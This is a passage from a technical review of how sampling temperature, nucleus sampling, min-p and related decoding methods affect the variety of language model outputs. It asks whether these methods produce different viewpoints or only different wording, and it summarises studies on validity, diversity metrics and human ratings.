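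*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) tested a form of cooling called whole-answer sharpening on reasoning questions, at a setting equivalent to temperature 0.25. For each question, it took the most common final answer from eight sampled solutions. Compared with ordinary sampling, sharpening made the results worse in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 percentage points. Part of the paper's explanation is that a correct answer may have several moderately likely routes leading to it, while a wrong answer has one very likely route. Sharpening then favours the single route, even though the others had more probability combined. The other part is that the same exponent affects some questions far more than others. Both effects would presumably apply to opinions too, so a position argued in many different ways would lose probability to one with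 a stock phrasing.

Whole-answer temperature has a strong theoretical argument behind it. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, a 2026 paper on diffusion language models, proves that it gives the best possible trade-off between quality and exploration. The proof defines quality as how probable the answers are, on average, under the original model, and exploration as entropy, a measure of how widely and evenly probability is spread over the possible texts. But paraphrases can raise entropy as much as new positions can, so the proof doesn't show whether whole-answer temperature produces different viewpoints.

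Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a real model, because the sum in the formula runs over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^1500 sequences of 300 tokens. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly regenerating parts of a text and accepting or rejecting each change. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that current approximations do not sample the intended distribution accurately with a realistic amount of computing.

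Raising the token-level temperature does not always make complete texts more varied. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that for a single choice, a higher temperature always makes the probabilities more even. For a sequence of choices, they construct a two-token model in which raising the temperature lowers the entropy of the complete texts over part of the temperature range. This happens when the higher temperature moves probability from an opening with many continuations to one with few. They leave open how often it happens in real models.

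The same mechanism can make variety of text and stance move in opposite directions. Suppose that "Yes" has a probability of 0.9 and 100 equally likely continuations, while "No" has a probability of 0.1 and only one continuation. At temperature 1, the answers have the same entropy as about 87 equally likely texts. At temperature 2, that number falls to about 55, while the share of "No" answers rises from 10% to 25%. A researcher who counted distinct texts would conclude that the higher temperature had reduced variety, even though opinion had become more evenly split.

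Under either method, repeated answers are independent draws and can cluster around one idea. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* proposes drawing a large pool of answers and selecting a set of answers that differ from each other.

### Valid answers that sampling rarely reaches

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of why temperature and cut-offs such as nucleus sampling recover so little variety. It defines two quantities using the set of all valid answers to a request. Validity is the total probability that the model gives to that set. Diversity is how evenly the model spreads probability over the set, on a scale where 1 means that all valid answers are equally likely. A token is valid if it can lead to at least one valid answer.

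They then identify two ways in which a model's probabilities can go wrong:

- Order calibration means that every valid token is at least as likely as every invalid one. Where it fails, any cut-off low enough to keep all the valid tokens will also keep some invalid ones.
- Shape calibration means that each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers that follow from it. Where it fails, a few valid tokens may take nearly all the probability even if the ranking is perfect.

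To test the ranking, they forced a model to continue from a particular token, let it finish the text by always choosing the most likely next token, and had another language model grade the result. In one test, Qwen3.5-35B was writing a very short story that began with "In". The tokens ranked 10,002nd and 35,007th led to stories set in "Eco-Station 42" and "Darth Vader's castle", which both received 10 out of 10. The token ranked 208th produced the misspelling "Ineeded", and its story received 7. Any cut-off in the ranking that keeps the first two tokens also keeps the third.

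The judge model's grades are imperfect, matching human labels about 81% of the time and those of GPT-5.4, another possible judge, about 73% of the time. Randomly sampling the continuations instead barely changed the results.

#### Why small losses compound

The first of their two theorems covers every method that ranks tokens and keeps those above a cut-off, including top-k, nucleus sampling, min-p and any ideal rule that picks a new cut-off at each step. It assumes that the method draws evenly from the tokens it keeps and that m of the steps are "hard", meaning that keeping invalid tokens to a very low level at such a step always makes a fixed share of the valid answers unreachable. Under these assumptions, if nearly all the output must be valid, the share of valid answers that remain reachable shrinks exponentially as m grows.

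The proof starts from the requirement that 90% of texts be valid, which limits the total of invalid tokens across the whole text. Suppose that keeping the invalid share below about 1% at a hard step excludes 10% of the valid answers. Under this limit, at most ten steps can exceed 1%, so in a text with 100 hard steps, at least 90 must each exclude a tenth of the remaining valid answers. Since 0.9^90 is about 0.00008, fewer than one valid answer in 10,000 can still appear.

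Whether viewpoints are lost depends largely on which answers disappear. If each lost tenth consists of unusual synonyms, one text in 10,000 could easily be enough to express every position on compulsory voting, since each position can be phrased in an enormous number of ways. But if the sides diverge at one of those hard steps, an entire stance could be lost. The theorem is about the number of texts, so it applies to both cases without distinguishing them.

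The second theorem concerns how much diversity is lost because of the shape of the probability distribution alone. It makes stricter assumptions than the first. The ranking is perfect, meaning that the valid tokens occupy the top ranks, and each token's probability is a fixed fraction of the probability of the token ranked above it. All valid answers also have the same length, and the number of valid tokens at each position does not depend on the text so far. Under these conditions, if temperature is set so that nearly all output is valid, diversity falls exponentially with the number of positions that offer a choice. As the permitted share of invalid output approaches zero, diversity at least halves with each such position.

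The case of two valid tokens shows why. If these are the two most likely tokens, and each token is q times as likely as the one above it, the invalid tokens have a combined probability of about q squared. Keeping that below 10% requires q to be under 0.32, so the two valid tokens must split at least as unevenly as 76 to 24. Keeping it below 1% requires a split of at least 91 to 9. To meet the earlier requirement that nine in ten 300-token answers contain no error, the combined probability of invalid tokens can be at most about 0.035% per token, which requires a split of roughly 98 to 2.

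In this idealised model, requiring error-free text is enough to produce the lopsided odds in the first example, without any preference for either side. Real probabilities need not follow this pattern. At a true point of disagreement, a model could put 50% on "Yes", 50% on "No" and almost nothing on the rest, which would let it be both balanced and error-free. Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe the geometric shape as a convenient approximation to the steep curves they found in real models.

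#### What the tests found

Their tests covered 14 language models. For the ranking tests, they took requests for stories, jokes, poems and similar items from a benchmark called NoveltyBench, and expanded the continuations up to three tokens deep. Even the best possible cut-offs could keep more valid tokens only by also keeping more invalid ones, and this trade-off became worse with each further token. Because three tokens is a short distance, the claim of exponential loss over a long text rests on the theorem. Larger models did only slightly better. When four in five of the retained tokens had to be valid, the share of valid continuations that survived was low and did not rise consistently with model size.

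They also tested an "oracle" filter that allowed only valid tokens. It applied only to the first two tokens, after which the model continued normally. For the standard methods, they tried a range of temperatures and cut-offs and reported the most diverse result with a validity of at least 0.8.

| Method | Embedding diversity (higher means more varied) | Self-BLEU (lower means more varied) |
|---|---|---|
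| Oracle filter | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Nucleus sampling (top-p) | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| No filtering | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Embedding diversity is the average distance between the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that another model produces and that are meant to capture each answer's meaning. Self-BLEU measures how many short runs of words the answers share. The gain from controlling just two tokens is impressive, and nucleus sampling did no better than having no filter. But the results varied considerably (0.40 ± 0.15 for the oracle). The oracle also drew evenly from the valid tokens it found, so some of its advantage may come from correcting the shape of the probability distribution as well as the ranking of tokens. Two opinions on voting may also be closer in content than a story about a castle and one about a space station.

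Two simpler tasks needed no judge because all the valid answers were known. In one, models had to produce two to four random digits. Every sequence was valid and each should have been equally likely, but Olmo-3-7B-Instruct strongly favoured a few. Raising the temperature spread the probability more evenly among the valid sequences, but invalid output grew faster. This trade-off between even spread and validity worsened as the sequences got longer, and was worse still when the digits also had to satisfy a condition on their sum.

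The other task was to name a random US state, which resembles a question that one or two tokens can answer. Raising the temperature again moved a large share of the probability to invalid output before the states became equally likely. But when Banayeeanzade and colleagues gave the filter the number of valid tokens at each step, without identifying them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached perfect validity and perfect diversity together. The model had ranked the valid tokens above all the others, so a cut-off at exactly that number excluded every invalid token even as the temperature rose.

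The state task is the most encouraging result for temperature on contested questions. If a model ranks "Yes" and "No" above all other tokens, and the system permits only those two, raising the temperature can bring their probabilities as close to equal as desired. Ordinary cut-offs are not based on where the valid answers end. A top-k of 2 would work at the stance token but would severely restrict word choice in the rest of the answer.

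None of these tasks involved a contested question, and the definition of diversity does not carry over easily to one. It treats all valid answers as equally desirable, which makes sense for digits and states. Applied to opinions, it would favour giving each position a share proportional to the number of valid ways to phrase it, as with whole-answer temperature. If there were ten times as many acceptable texts in favour of compulsory voting as against it, a model with perfect shape calibration would favour it ten to one.

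The compounding results may also matter less for stances than for texts, because the losses they describe grow with the number of token positions that offer a choice, and a stance may depend on only one or a few of those. But the temperature at those few positions is limited by how high it can go at the hundreds of others before the text degrades. A system could avoid this limit by raising the temperature only at the deciding positions, but it would first have to find them, and the resampling method that Bigelow and colleagues used took about a million tokens per answer. On a survey question with fixed options, the position of the deciding token is known in advance.

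## Tests of whether diversity measures detect meaning or wording

Most decoding experiments reduce a set of answers to a single diversity score. The score can rise because the answers take new positions or because they use new words, and the common measures differ in how well they distinguish these causes.

### What each measure can miss

The simplest measures count words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams (runs of n words) in a set of answers divided by the total number of n-grams, so a score of 1 means that nothing repeats. For three pairs of the answers on compulsory voting, ignoring punctuation, it gives:

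| Pair | Single words | Two-word runs |
|---|---|---|
| Duty answer and its rewording | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Duty answer and legitimacy answer | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Duty answer and liberty answer | 0.75 | 0.85 |

By both counts, the two answers that disagree are the least varied pair, and a new reason scores almost the same as a rewording. Self-BLEU, which counts shared runs of words, has the same weakness. The duty and liberty answers share the run "and the law should", while the duty answer and its rewording share no two consecutive words.

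Distinct-n also tends to fall as answers get longer, because common words recur. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) therefore also uses an adjusted version, which divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected in a text of that length.

A model can also easily raise its score on a word-based diversity measure without varying its meaning. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) compared two rewards for variety during training, one based on a classifier that groups answers by meaning and the other on n-grams that appear in no other answer. The n-gram reward produced significantly less variety of meaning than the classifier reward. On maths problems, the model often earned the n-gram reward by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was.

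*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) classifies embedding distance as a measure of content and n-gram counts as measures of form. But an embedding may capture a text's topic much better than its stance. The duty and liberty answers are both about whether the law should make people vote, so their embeddings could easily be close together.

Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested whether embeddings capture stance by using three embedding models to find arguments that supported or attacked a claim. With the best model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments addressed the right claim from the wrong side. If each claim had equal numbers of arguments for and against, a model that ignored stance would retrieve about 50% from the wrong side. Further training on opposed arguments cut the error to 2%, which shows that embeddings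 can represent stance, though ordinary ones do it poorly. The test compared requests with arguments, whereas diversity measures compare answers with each other, so the error rate doesn't transfer directly to diversity scores.

The Vendi score estimates how many different answers a set effectively contains. It starts from a table of similarities between every pair of answers and computes the table's eigenvalues, which show how much of the variation lies in each independent direction. With the eigenvalues λ scaled to add up to 1, the formula is:

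Vendi score = exp(−sum of λ × ln λ)

Errors in the similarity measure carry over to the Vendi score. For two answers with similarity s, the scaled eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, which give a score of 1 for identical answers and 2 for completely dissimilar ones. If an embedding gave the duty and liberty answers a similarity of 0.9, they would count as only 1.22 answers, even though they are opposites.

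*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) gives an example where embeddings help. One set of four sentences about a couple walking a dog includes a walk without the dog, while another set mostly rearranges the same sentence. The rearrangements count as more varied under self-BLEU, but the first set has the higher embedding-based Vendi score, 2.7 compared with 1.9.

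Even so, two sources of text can have the same diversity score but different content. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) used a closely related entropy to compare an OLMo model with its training data. At a temperature of about 1.9, the two scores matched, but more of the model's text fell outside the range of the real continuations, and an independent language model assigned it a lower probability.

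Inference classifiers come closer to detecting differences in stance. They predict whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Averaging the contradiction scores over all pairs gives a measure of disagreement. This measure should separate the duty answer from the liberty answer without counting the rewording as a difference. It would probably also miss the legitimacy answer, because a second reason for the same policy doesn't contradict the first. And two answers in favour that gave different turnout figures would contradict each other without differing in viewpoint.

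*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) uses the same kind of classifier to group answers that imply each other. The spread of probability over the groups is called semantic entropy. Ideally, the five voting answers would form four groups, with only the duty answer and its rewording together. The method suits short factual answers better than long opinions. Two 300-word defences of civic duty will each contain some detail that the other lacks, so neither fully implies the other, and a strict classifier would count them as two meanings.

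*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found that the correlation between semantic entropy and other diversity measures, most of them word-based, varied across three datasets. It argues that a measure of ideas rather than wording should behave this way. That may be right, but a random score would also correlate poorly with word-based measures, so semantic entropy must be checked separately against human judgment.

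The most flexible option is to ask a language model to label each answer's stance or judge whether two answers express different views, but such judges have biases. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two sets was more diverse, it picked the second in 87% of cases, although they had randomized the order. They then had it score each set separately five times, and the resulting preferences matched those of human annotators 80.6% of the time.

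### Tevet and Berant's two tests

Tevet and Berant tested diversity measures on three tasks: writing the last sentence of a five-sentence story, replying to a Reddit comment, and completing a three-word prompt taken from film dialogue.

In the first test, called the decoding test, language models wrote sets of ten responses at 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2. MASS, a model fine-tuned for each task, wrote the story endings and replies, and GPT-2-large completed the prompts. Tevet and Berant calculated how closely each measure's ranking of the sets followed temperature, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Ten crowdworkers provided the human scores by rating the diversity of each set from 1 to 5.

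| Correlation with temperature | Story endings | Replies | Prompt completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| N-gram cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| BERT-STS | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Human rating of the set | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

The three measures with BERT in their names use neural networks to estimate how similar two sentences are. Sentence-BERT does so by comparing embeddings.

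In the second test, the content test, people wrote the responses. Each writer gave five answers that differed as much as possible in content and structure, then rephrased one of them five times without changing its meaning. This produced 100 sets with high content diversity and 100 with low content diversity for each task, all with plenty of variety in wording. The table gives each measure's correlation with the type of set, followed by the share of sets that the best possible cut-off would classify correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

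| Correlation and accuracy | Story endings | Replies | Prompt completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.57, 77% | 0.34, 67% | 0.33, 68% |
| N-gram cosine similarity | 0.56, 77% | 0.33, 66% | 0.36, 67% |
| BERT-STS | 0.60, 78% | 0.46, 72% | 0.65, 82% |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.77, 90% | 0.59, 79% | 0.68, 81% |
| BERTScore | 0.59, 77% | 0.49, 74% | 0.40, 69% |
| Human rating of diversity | 0.85, 95% | 0.63, 81% | 0.78, 89% |
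| Human rating of content only | 0.84, 94% | 0.67, 83% | 0.75, 88% |
| Human rating of form only | 0.35, 65% | 0.56, 79% | 0.40, 68% |

Human ratings of diversity did better than every automatic measure on all three tasks, though on replies they led Sentence-BERT by only two percentage points. The n-gram measures also did better than chance, probably because people can hardly change what they say without changing some words.

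### Does temperature mostly change form?

Tevet and Berant concluded that decoding settings mostly affect form. They reasoned that n-gram measures track temperature more closely than human ratings do, yet are poor at detecting content. If temperature changed content as much as wording, one would expect human ratings to track it at least as closely as the n-gram measures do.

The results for the automatic measures are good evidence for this view. Sentence-BERT was the best overall at detecting content and among the worst at tracking temperature, while distinct n-grams showed the reverse pattern. Results for nucleus sampling were similar. As the threshold p rose from 0.1 to 1 on the prompt-completion task, its correlation was 0.84 with distinct n-grams and 0.63 with Sentence-BERT. The study did not test diverse beam search.

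But human ratings also rose with temperature, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.81, and the gap between them and the n-gram counts may have other explanations. Human ratings are noisier than n-gram counts, which are exact. Pilot raters also gave low diversity scores to badly written sets, and high temperatures produce worse writing. Tevet and Berant told the raters to ignore quality, but they may not have fully done so.

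The result depends on the statistic, since the correlations above compare only rankings. Tevet and Berant also measured how closely each diversity measure followed a straight line as temperature rose. For the replies, human ratings scored 0.77 and n-gram cosine similarity scored 0.60. The n-gram measure was already near its maximum at low temperatures, while human ratings rose more steadily. This statistic therefore gives no sign that temperature changes only superficial features.

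The human ratings can't settle the question either, because raters had trouble separating form from content. When asked only about form in the content test, they still gave higher scores to the sets with more varied content, although the writers had varied the wording in both kinds of set. So a rise in ratings with temperature could reflect new wording, new content or both.

The range's starting point of 0.2 also matters. In one example, a character reports a fire next door, and at temperature 0.25 four of the five endings shown are "It was a fire," so almost any change adds content. At 1.1, the endings include firefighters arriving just in time, but also the fire turning out to be a mechanic. The test shows that temperature changes wording, but not how much it changes meaning. Neither MASS nor GPT-2 had received the alignment training that chatbots receive, and none of the tasks required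 taking a position on a contested issue.

### Later tests

*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) tested a new measure on the same texts. The responses are fed one after another to a base model, Qwen2.5-3B, and the score is how unpredictable the last one remains given the others. This score correlated strongly with temperature (0.78 to 0.93). But the measure that tracked temperature better was again worse at detecting content: on Tevet and Berant's larger collection of about 6,000 human-written sets, the new score classified content diversity correctly in only 67% to 78% of cases, against 83% to 90% for Sentence-BERT.

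Khoriaty and colleagues also found a flaw in the collection that puts their own score at a disadvantage. Writers tended to pick specific, dramatic answers to rephrase, and these are harder for a language model to predict than typical answers in the high-diversity sets. Since they reused the 2020 texts, their results don't show how newer models respond to temperature.

Zhang and colleagues used newer models, including GPT-4-turbo and Llama 3.1, to test 12 diversity measures on sentences about everyday situations. The n-gram measures worked reasonably well on good sentences but overrated the variety of nonsensical ones, including sentences whose words had been randomly shuffled. Embedding-based measures were reliable on both. The study didn't vary temperature, but it suggests that n-gram measures will exaggerate variety most at high temperatures, where text starts to become incoherent. Zhang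 and colleagues assessed the measures against GPT-4o's scores, so their findings depend on how accurate those scores are.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two sampling settings for a base model across a range of tasks. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 while raising top-p from 0.7 to 0.95 reduced a length-adjusted version of distinct-n by 18%, an embedding measure by 11% and a measure based on an inference classifier by 3%. This order fits the idea that temperature mainly affects wording, but the comparison does not isolate temperature, because raising top-p works in the opposite direction. The percentages are also only roughly comparable because the three measures use different scales.

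*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) found that a higher temperature increased the embedding distance between stories from Llama-3.1-8B. In a version of the model trained for diversity, a higher temperature slightly increased the variety of names, style and tone but hardly changed the range of genres. The embedding distance between stories can therefore rise because their details vary, even when the kind of story stays the same.

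Vocabulary and register are both part of form, but temperature seems to change a model's vocabulary more readily than its register. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) compared English and Czech texts generated at temperatures 0 and 1. Vocabulary was at least as rich at temperature 1 as at temperature 0 in every case except DeepSeek's Czech. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found no systematic effect of temperature on style in either of the two languages it examined.

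Some studies found more benefit from raising the temperature. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that output diversity kept increasing as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 2.0. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that, in simulations with several models, variety of meaning within a run was generally greatest at intermediate temperatures. Some text at temperature 2 was fragmented.

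### Which differences are useful

A general-purpose score also doesn't account for what the user asked for. The classification of requests mentioned earlier, from *LLM Output Homogenization is Task Dependent* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025), has eight categories, each with its own definition of a useful difference.

The researchers sampled five responses to each of 300 prompts. Three judge models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided whether each pair of responses differed in the way that mattered for the prompt's category. The judges agreed with two human annotators about 79% of the time, roughly as often as the annotators agreed with each other. The table shows how many of GPT-4o's five responses were different in this sense. For the last column, GPT-4o wrote all five responses together after an instruction that described the useful kind of difference.

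| Category and example | Useful difference | Temperature 0 | Temperature 2 | Specific instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer: the largest Spanish-speaking country | None | 1.21 | 2.10 | 1.04 |
| Several correct answers: name a Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer | 1.14 | 1.69 | 4.91 |
| Random choice: roll an imaginary die | Another option | 1.55 | 2.82 | 5.00 |
| Problem with one solution: count the divisors of 196 | Another method | 1.30 | 1.30 | 2.47 |
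| Open design problem: an energy-saving room | Another solution | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Encyclopedia question: why Isaac Newton is famous | Another factual perspective | 1.16 | 1.26 | 3.47 |
| Creative writing: a riddle | Other creative elements | 1.20 | 1.58 | 3.92 |
| Advice or opinion: a Mother's Day gift | Another view | 1.02 | 1.23 | 4.12 |

The last row comes closest to a direct test of Tevet and Berant's conclusion on newer models. At temperature 2, five answers to a request for advice or an opinion contained 1.23 different views on average, so at least three-quarters of these prompts produced only one. Jain and colleagues also measured vocabulary difference (the share of words that two answers don't have in common) and embedding distance for the same answers:

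| Advice and opinions | Setting | Vocabulary difference | Embedding distance | Different views out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Temperature 0 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| | Temperature 2 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 1.23 |
| | Specific instruction | 0.87 | 0.12 | 4.12 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Temperature 0 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 1.08 |
| | Temperature 1 (its maximum) | 0.65 | 0.03 | 1.22 |
| | Specific instruction | 0.87 | 0.12 | 4.17 |
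| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Temperature 0 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 1.06 |
| | Temperature 2 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 1.56 |
| | Specific instruction | 0.86 | 0.11 | 3.83 |

For GPT-4o, raising the temperature from 0 to 2 achieved about 72% of the gain in vocabulary difference that came from asking for different views, 27% of the gain in embedding distance and 7% of the gain in views. The order is the same for the other two models. An experimenter who measured only vocabulary would conclude that a high temperature was nearly as good as asking for different views.

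The counts of views may be somewhat low because Jain and colleagues grouped responses connected by a chain of "equivalent" judgments. In the voting example, if the judges considered the two-sided answer equivalent to both the duty answer and the liberty answer, all three would count as one view. The experiment also kept top-p at 0.9, which may have excluded some unusual openings. The category has only 64 prompts, and not all of them are political. These limitations could change the figures, but they probably don't explain a gap between 1.23 and 4.12, since the instructed responses went through the same judging and grouping.

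The instruction reduced quality somewhat. Jain and colleagues describe the loss as negligible when judges use a checklist written for each prompt, but GPT-4o's average score for advice and opinions was 4.05 out of 5 with the instruction, compared with 4.76 at temperature 2.

Temperature 2 produced more variety on questions with one correct answer than on requests for opinions. The choice of questions probably explains much of this. Of the 71 prompts with one correct answer, 50 came from SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions on which GPT-4o is right less than 40% of the time. A model that is guessing spreads its probability over several answers, so a higher temperature produces more of them. On requests for opinions, GPT-4o seems to have put most of its probability on one view, so a higher temperature would add little variety.

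## Decoding experiments: variety gained and quality lost

Researchers began measuring variety and quality together around 2019. Holtzman and colleagues compared nucleus sampling with beam search, plain sampling and top-k sampling on long passages, and concluded that nucleus sampling came closest to human writing on both measures. *Comparison of Diverse Decoding Methods from Conditional Language Models* (Ippolito, Kriz and colleagues, 2019) surveyed a range of decoding methods and found that generating extra candidates and then filtering them could add variety without reducing quality. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) compared methods at settings that ranged from cautious to erratic. Nucleus sampling did best when quality mattered more than variety, but all the methods did about equally well when variety was the priority.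 The study also confirmed that the text to which a model assigns the highest probability is often poor.

Most later experiments use tasks such as inventing products, guessing rules, writing code and captioning photos. Researchers can check whether an answer is valid on many of these tasks, which is hard to do with opinions, so they can separate useful variety from mistakes. They can also find how high a setting can go before the text breaks down, and that limit probably doesn't depend much on the subject. But these tasks can't show whether a model would change sides on a political question. Alignment training may steer a model firmly towards one position on a contested issue, or towards taking none, but it is unlikely to steer the model as firmly towards one fitness product. If anything, then, these tasks should make temperature look more useful than it would be for viewpoints.

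### Temperature and new ideas

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) compared ideas for fitness products from people and from GPT-4o. Each of 99 people and 99 separate model sessions produced ten ideas, one after another. A language model sorted every idea by the health goal it served, the psychological need it met and the form of the product. These three dimensions had 28 categories in total, which allowed 810 combinations.

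They used categories because embedding similarity had not reliably shown which ideas were alike. Two people's suggestions about eating more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37 because they were worded differently. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, both proposed by the model, had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app.

| Source of 990 ideas | Categories used | Combinations used |
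|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, temperature 1.0 | 22 | 89 |
| GPT-4o, temperature 1.5 | 23 | 97 |
| People | 28 | 209 |

Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 closed about 7% of the gap between the model and people in the number of combinations. Deng and colleagues give no margin of error for these counts, so that small gain could be partly chance. At temperature 2.0, the text was often too garbled to sort into categories.

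GPT-4o could produce a wider range of ideas. It reached 264 combinations, more than people did, when each session began with a description of an ordinary person and the model had to write short titles and make them more distinct before expanding them. Temperature 1.5 left most of those combinations unused. The same study tested gpt-5.6-sol, a newer reasoning model with no temperature setting, which used only 68 combinations with the basic instruction.

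Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024) report a more favourable result for temperature in *Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning*. They gave GPT-4o-mini a few examples of inputs and outputs, such as lists of numbers before and after a change, and asked it to guess the rule and write it as a short program. They counted two programs as the same if both gave the same outputs for the same inputs, so differences in wording alone, such as renamed variables, did not count.

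Repeated sampling at temperature 1 produced many duplicates. On the number-list problems that the model failed to solve, eight attempts contained an average of 2.92 different rules, and 32 attempts contained 7.89. Lee and colleagues then tried seven temperatures from 0 to 2. The number of different rules, which reflects variety of content rather than wording, rose with temperature up to about 1.33 and then levelled off.

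Variety may have levelled off because raising the temperature further adds little, or because the sampling method also changed. At temperatures 1.67 and 2.0, many responses contained no usable program, so the researchers added nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95 at those two settings. This removed the unusable responses, but it may also have removed some of the variety that a higher temperature would have added. Either way, a user at these temperatures must choose between unreadable text and a cut-off that limits the effect of temperature.

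Accuracy stopped improving at a lower temperature, about 1.0. Between 1.0 and 1.33 the model kept finding new rules, but they didn't help it solve more problems. A faulty program counts as a new rule if its outputs differ from those of the other programs, so some of the added variety presumably came from errors.

Lee and colleagues got better results by asking the model to list several concepts that might explain the examples and then write one program from each. With eight programs per problem, the average number of different rules rose from 4.21 to 4.58, and accuracy across four sets of problems rose from 39.2% to 43.7%.

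### Randomness and coverage

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, measured precision and recall, two quantities borrowed from classification. Precision is the share of a model's output that is plausible as human text, or correct if the task has right answers. Recall is the share of human text, or of correct answers, that the model's output covers. They chose these quantities because gibberish would score well on most measures of variety, but its recall would be close to zero.

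They prove an upper limit on recall at any temperature t:

recall ≤ (1/λ) × s × e^(ZL/t)

Here s is the share of all possible token sequences of length L that people might write, Z is the largest gap between any two of the model's raw scores, and λ sets how strictly the measure judges coverage. As the temperature rises, the exponential term falls towards 1 and the limit falls towards s/λ. Since almost all token sequences are nonsense, s is tiny. The tokens that made up 90% of a strong model's probability were on average less than 0.1% of the vocabulary on programming problems and about 4% on stories.

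This explains why recall must eventually collapse, but not whether it rises first. Verine and colleagues tested that with an artificial task in which a model wrote pairs of two-digit numbers followed by their product in a simplified arithmetic. They made some leading digits rare in the training data, so the model produced them too seldom. Raising the temperature made the model produce the rare digits more often, and recall rose. Past a certain point, the model began to make arithmetic errors, and recall fell to zero.

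The task resembles a contested question on which one side is neglected. A rare first digit corresponds to opening an answer with "No", and the product corresponds to the argument that must follow. Raising the temperature can recover the rare opening as long as the model still completes the rest correctly.

The initial rise in recall was much smaller on real tasks. Verine and colleagues had Llama 3.1 models attempt 165 difficult programming problems at temperatures from 0.2 to 2. They measured precision as the success rate of a single attempt, and recall as the additional success from having 100 attempts. On these problems and on short stories, raising the temperature increased recall little or not at all before reducing it. Lowering the temperature improved precision in nearly every case and always reduced recall.

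They concluded that coverage has to come from training. One of their alternatives to standard training ignores tokens that the model already predicts confidently enough, so more of the training effort goes to the unusual ones. For Olmo-1B, a small model trained on stories, this raised recall from 8.9 to 12.6 and barely changed precision, which went from 81.4 to 81.3. For Llama-3.2-3B, it raised recall from 8.1 to 19.0 but lowered precision from 77.4 to 59.9. The alternatives were also less stable than standard training.

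A model trained this way can run at a lower temperature to recover some precision. Temperature seems to be better at narrowing a wide distribution than at widening a narrow one, so raising it is probably a poor way to get neglected viewpoints out of a finished model.

### The dispute over min-p

If high temperatures fail because they let in useless tokens, a better cut-off might make them usable. Nguyen and colleagues proposed min-p for this purpose. Their results for Mistral 7B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, give the percentage of correct answers:

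| Method | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1.0 | Temp. 1.5 | Temp. 2.0 | Temp. 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 29.6 | 17.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Nucleus sampling | 36.1 | 27.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Min-p | 35.2 | 30.9 | 18.4 | 6.2 | 0.0 |

Min-p clearly slows the decline. At temperature 1.5 it still solves about half as many problems as at 0.7, while nucleus sampling solves almost none. But every method in the table does best at the lowest temperature. On graduate-level science questions, min-p scored 24.6% at temperature 3.0, where nucleus sampling scored 0.5%. Those questions have four options each, so guessing would score 25%, and min-p scored only 29.2% at temperature 0.7. Min-p kept the answers readable, which is useful, but the model was hardly better than chance at any setting.

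Nguyen and colleagues also asked people to rate stories by Llama 3 70B for quality and variety on a scale from 1 to 10. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had 54 participants. Each person read three stories per setting, all responses to the same short request for a creative story.

| Average variety rating | Temp. 1.0 | Temp. 2.0 | Temp. 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.1 | 2.40 | 1.83 | 2.25 |
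| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 | 7.04 | 7.66 | 7.49 |
| Min-p, threshold 0.05 | 7.74 | 7.96 | 7.66 |

Tripling the temperature changed the ratings by less than half a point, while widening the nucleus from p = 0.1 to p = 0.9 raised them by about five points. This is partly because the software removed the least likely tokens before applying temperature, so a higher temperature could only redistribute probability among the tokens that remained, and at p = 0.1 there was usually only one. The ratings for each setting also depend on one set of three stories, so another set might have scored differently.

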